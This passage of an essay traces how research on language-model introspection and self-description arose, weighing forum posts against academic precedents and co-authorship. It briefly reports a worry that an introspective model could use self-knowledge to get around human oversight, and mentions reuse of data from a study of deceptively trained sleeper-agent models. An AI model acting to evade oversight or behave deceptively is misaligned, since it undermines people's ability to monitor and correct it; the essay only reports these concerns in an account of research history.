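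Both reasons also appear in *Looking Inward*. When Evans explained why the research mattered, he did not mention the paper's other main concern, that an introspective model might use its self-knowledge to get around human oversight. That concern is the paper's clearest link to Cotra's forum post, but its omission suggests that it was not what drew him to the subject. But his example about honesty is also close to forum concerns, since the unintended goal in it is the "mesa-objective" on Kokotajlo's list.

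Evans didn't mention any forum post about self-knowledge in the interview. He also didn't mention the 2022 calibration studies by Lin et al., which he co-wrote, and Kadavath et al. Filan asked him why introspection mattered and how the experiments worked, but not where the idea came from, so we can't infer much from either omission.

In the interview, Evans also misremembered some details of the paper, which was then eight months old. He guessed that the team had fine-tuned its models on 5,000 to 10,000 examples, and added that he would have to check. Binder and colleagues give the figure as 30,000. The team had also tested how models respond to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", but Evans at first thought it had not, then said he might be misremembering. These small slips are no reason to doubt what he said about his motives, but a recollection of who first suggested an idea, perhaps years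 earlier, would need support from documents written at the time.

### How the team explained its design in 2024

The researchers explained their design when they announced the paper on LessWrong, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), and answered readers' comments. In a reply describing their "original thinking", a team member said they had wanted to study introspection about inner states, but nobody could yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to check its reports about them. A model might also have inner states that no human language describes. They therefore chose to study something they could measure, a model's knowledge of its own behaviour.

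According to this account, the team chose self-prediction to solve a practical problem. The account doesn't explain why they compared two models, but another reply helps explain that. When a reader suggested asking a model for the probabilities of several possible responses, the researchers pointed to existing work on whether models know what they know. They said they hadn't found much on whether a model predicts its own range of responses better than a second model does, but they linked to one paper with "mixed but encouraging results". Kadavath and colleagues had used the same phrase for their own comparison of two models, so the linked paper is almost certainly theirs.

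In the reply, the team names the same precedent as in the related-work section of *Looking Inward*. They don't mention Kokotajlo's proposal, though it would have been natural to do so there, since it was apparently on the same site by then. They may have left it out because it contained no real results, or they may not have known of it. None of the readers in the discussion brought it up either, and nobody claimed to have thought of the test first.

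In a third exchange, one reader doubted that research on introspection could get far, arguing that the only important questions are those whose answers nobody can check. A researcher replied that there are very large and varied sets of questions with known answers, and that these might help with questions where the truth is disputed or hard to establish. One example was to ask a model which three words, if deleted from a text, would most change its rating of the text's quality. Using checkable questions in this way is essentially the plan that Perez and Long had published in 2023.

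### A separate origin for learned self-description

Evans told Filan that *Tell me about yourself* was "very much" a follow-up to *Connecting the Dots*, though he did not conceive the later paper as a follow-up to *Looking Inward*. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and others, including Evans and Jan Betley, published *Connecting the Dots* in June 2024. In one of its experiments, they fine-tuned a model on pairs of numbers that followed a hidden rule. If the rule was to double the first number, one example might contain 2 and 4, and another 3 and 6. No single pair was enough to identify the rule, but after training the model could sometimes write it as computer code.

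*Tell me about yourself* uses the same method, but the hidden pattern is a habit, such as always choosing the gamble, and the researchers ask the model to describe itself instead of a mathematical function. Learned self-description therefore comes from research on out-of-context reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues classify it the same way, and cite *Connecting the Dots* and the 2023 paper *Taken out of context* for the underlying ability.

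This links learned self-description to the forums, because *Taken out of context* was part of an effort to measure situational awareness. A concern like Cotra's seems to have helped start the research that produced the main experiment, and not just some additional tests as in *Looking Inward*. However, Evans names no forum post as the source of that research.

One task also used insecure code examples from *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier Anthropic paper about models trained to behave deceptively. Evans suggested the examples, and by his account the team just wanted another behaviour to test. Reusing the dataset shows that the researchers knew the paper, but not that they got the idea of self-description from it.

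Papers from the same group are also easy to confuse. Filan had prepared carefully for the interview, but he attributed *Connecting the Dots* to Lukas Berglund, the first author of *Taken out of context*, and Evans had to correct him. So an outsider's memory of which paper inspired which is weak evidence.

### Who had worked with whom

A small number of people wrote many of the texts on both sides of this history. The table lists the most relevant ones.

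| Person | Earlier texts | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Owain Evans | The 2022 study by Lin and colleagues; *Taken out of context*; *Connecting the Dots* | *Looking Inward*; *Tell me about yourself* |
| Ethan Perez | The 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues; a 2022 Alignment Forum proposal; the 2023 paper with Long | *Looking Inward* |
| Robert Long | A 2023 article on introspection; the 2023 paper with Perez | *Looking Inward* |
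| Tomasz Korbak | *Taken out of context* | *Looking Inward* |
| Jan Betley | *Connecting the Dots* | *Tell me about yourself* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The 2022 proposal; *Taken out of context* | Neither |

The contribution statement in *Looking Inward* credits Evans with the original idea and framing, Perez with helping to start the project, and Long with helping on the definitions. All three had already written about what language models know about themselves.

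Perez's involvement is the most informative, because he co-wrote the 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues compared two models' predictions. Evans also had some contact with that study, since Kadavath and colleagues credit him with one of its examples. This overlap in authors makes it much less likely that the team found the precedent only after designing its own experiment. It's still possible, since the 2022 study had dozens of authors and some may have paid little attention to a comparison that took up part of one section.

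Kokotajlo's connection to the team is weaker. He wrote *Taken out of context* with Evans and Korbak, and it came out in September 2023, about five months before his proposal went online. He noted in the proposal that he had left one section unfinished because he had started working on tests, especially for situational awareness, which became the subject of the paper. He could have shown Evans and Korbak the proposal or described it to them, but their shared authorship does not show that he did, or that they used it, and none of the three appears to have said so publicly.

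Long's account supports the link between *Looking Inward* and his earlier work with Perez. In his 2026 reading list, *Internal experience machines*, he recalls that the two of them had proposed training models on questions about themselves with verifiable answers, "as Binder and others have since done". *Looking Inward* cites that proposal mainly for the idea that self-reports could bear on moral status, while Long describes it as a plan that the experiment carried out. He worked on both papers and so had direct knowledge, but he also has an interest in seeing the later one as fulfilling the earlier. His remark applies only to the training, since he and Perez had not proposed training a second model to predict the first.

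Long's reading list begins with calibration, represented by the studies from Lin, Kadavath and their colleagues, and omits Kokotajlo's proposal. This is similar to the picture in *Looking Inward*, but Long says he borrowed some of the list's organisation from the related-work section of a paper by Jack Lindsey, so it is not fully independent confirmation. He also warns that the list is far from complete. He does not seem to have omitted the proposal out of dislike for informal writing, since for background on the identity of AI models he shares a collection that includes janus and Byrnes, both well known for their LessWrong posts.

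### What online discussion contributed after publication

One of the clearest links between the forums and the papers came after the first version of *Looking Inward*. A reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suspected that the word "you" in the questions put the outside model at a disadvantage, and suggested asking about "model X" instead. The researchers agreed that this was possible and said they had not tested it but were interested in doing so. The conference version includes almost exactly this test, and Evans later told Filan that the wording made no difference.

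The comment may have prompted the test, but Binder and colleagues had already raised the issue in a footnote to the first version, where they said that early experiments gave them little reason to worry about it. A conference reviewer could also have asked for a proper check.

Another reader objected to the definition of introspection. The reader argued that training produces the whole model, so every fact about its behaviour is in some sense derivable from the training data and nothing could count as introspective. The researchers replied that a model also depends on random starting values, and that in practice they only asked whether a second model could work out the fact. In the conference version, they acknowledged that a better second model might succeed where theirs failed, which is close to the gap the reader had identified. During the discussion, one of the researchers also told a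 critic that his comments had helped improve the paper.

None of this would appear in a count of forum posts among the references, because researchers seldom cite a comment when they take up its suggestion. The forum therefore seems to have played a larger part in revising *Looking Inward* than the paper's single forum citation suggests, though the only direct evidence of this is the thanks to the critic.

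The causal-bypassing objection is easier to trace. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett published it on LessWrong in November 2025, and Atkinson and colleagues cited it in October 2026 when they argued that an accurate self-report is not enough to count as introspection. They call a report "faithful" if it matches the model's behaviour and "grounded" if the process it describes also causes the report, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

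Plunkett is an author of both texts, however, so this was not a case of academics picking up an idea from a separate online community. He and Morris had also worked together on the earlier study in which GPT-4o reported its learned preferences. They used LessWrong to describe a weakness in a whole class of experiments, including their own, and Plunkett then worked with colleagues at a university on a way to address it. He now works at Eleos AI Research, which *Looking Inward* lists as Long's organisation, so these lines of research are now also connected through a workplace.

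Concept injection spread through informal channels even faster. Lindsey published his experiments in October 2025. In November, Neev Parikh released code that repeated them on openly available models. In December, Theia Vogel published the post *Small models can introspect, too*, and in February 2026, under the name Pearson-Vogel, she released the paper *Latent Introspection* with three co-authors. Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, then built on Parikh's code and cited Vogel's post and the later paper.

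Lederman and Mahowald also checked Vogel's main finding on larger models. She had reported that small models which deny noticing an injected concept still give the answer "yes" a higher probability than usual. Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which their two models had answered "no" and used the logit lens, from nostalgebraist's LessWrong post, to examine the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the middle layers. The ratio of "yes" to "no" there was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, before the last layers reduced it again. An injection had the opposite effect on questions whose answer was obviously no, so a general leaning towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

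Vogel's post played the same role as a forum post but appeared on her personal website. Counting only citations of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would therefore underestimate how much these researchers draw on quick, unreviewed writing. They mostly take code, methods and early results from it. The logit lens and Vogel's finding contributed to how researchers study self-knowledge, but they don't show whether the idea of studying it came from a forum.

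Reference lists also rarely record academic conversations. In their acknowledgements, Lederman and Mahowald thank Lindsey, whose experiment they were repeating, and the participants in a workshop on AI metacognition that Cameron Buckner organised at the University of Florida. Coefficient Giving funds their work and that of David Bau, who co-wrote the October 2026 paper with Atkinson and Plunkett. Cotra worked at the same organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, when she wrote her 2022 post. Shared funding can help explain why academics take up a subject, but it isn't evidence of where they found an experiment's design.

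### Two readings of the origins

One could reasonably argue that the experiments restate forum ideas without credit, or that researchers studying calibration and self-reports reached the same test independently, but nobody appears to have argued either in print.

Binder and colleagues may have borrowed from Kokotajlo without crediting him. His proposal combined the comparison between models with the prediction of hypothetical behaviour, and they contrast introspection with knowledge from training data much as he did. Two members of their team had written a paper with him, and the team used LessWrong. His proposal was apparently public by February 2024, and the team ran at least the GPT-4o experiments after that, because the version they used dates from May 2024. The missing citation is only weak evidence against borrowing, because they could cite Kadavath and colleagues for the comparison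 between models instead.

The case that the ideas came from research on calibration and self-reports relies on the team members' earlier work. Evans had co-written a calibration paper that came out two months before Kokotajlo wrote his document. Perez had worked on the study that compared two models, and that study, unlike Kokotajlo's example, trained the outside model on the other model's record. Perez and Long's proposal then included both the question about a model's own response and the contrast between introspection and training data. All three later worked on *Looking Inward*, which cites each of these papers.

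This second account explains more of the experiment, including the fair treatment of the outside model, and every step in it is documented. The borrowing account depends on a conversation or a reading that nobody has reported, and each similarity used to support it has another source within the team. Kokotajlo may still have influenced the project. He could have mentioned his idea to Evans or Korbak and made them more interested in a test whose parts they already knew, but the surviving documents would look the same either way.

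"Independently" is also too strong if it means without the forums, because Perez and Long's paper grew out of Perez's Alignment Forum post. Perez himself brought the idea to *Looking Inward*, which cites the paper that developed it. This route wasn't hidden, although the reference list includes the paper and not the post.

The remaining uncertainty is mainly about Kokotajlo's document. A dated plan for the *Looking Inward* project could reduce it. Kokotajlo, Evans or Korbak could also reduce it by saying whether the document circulated before it appeared online.
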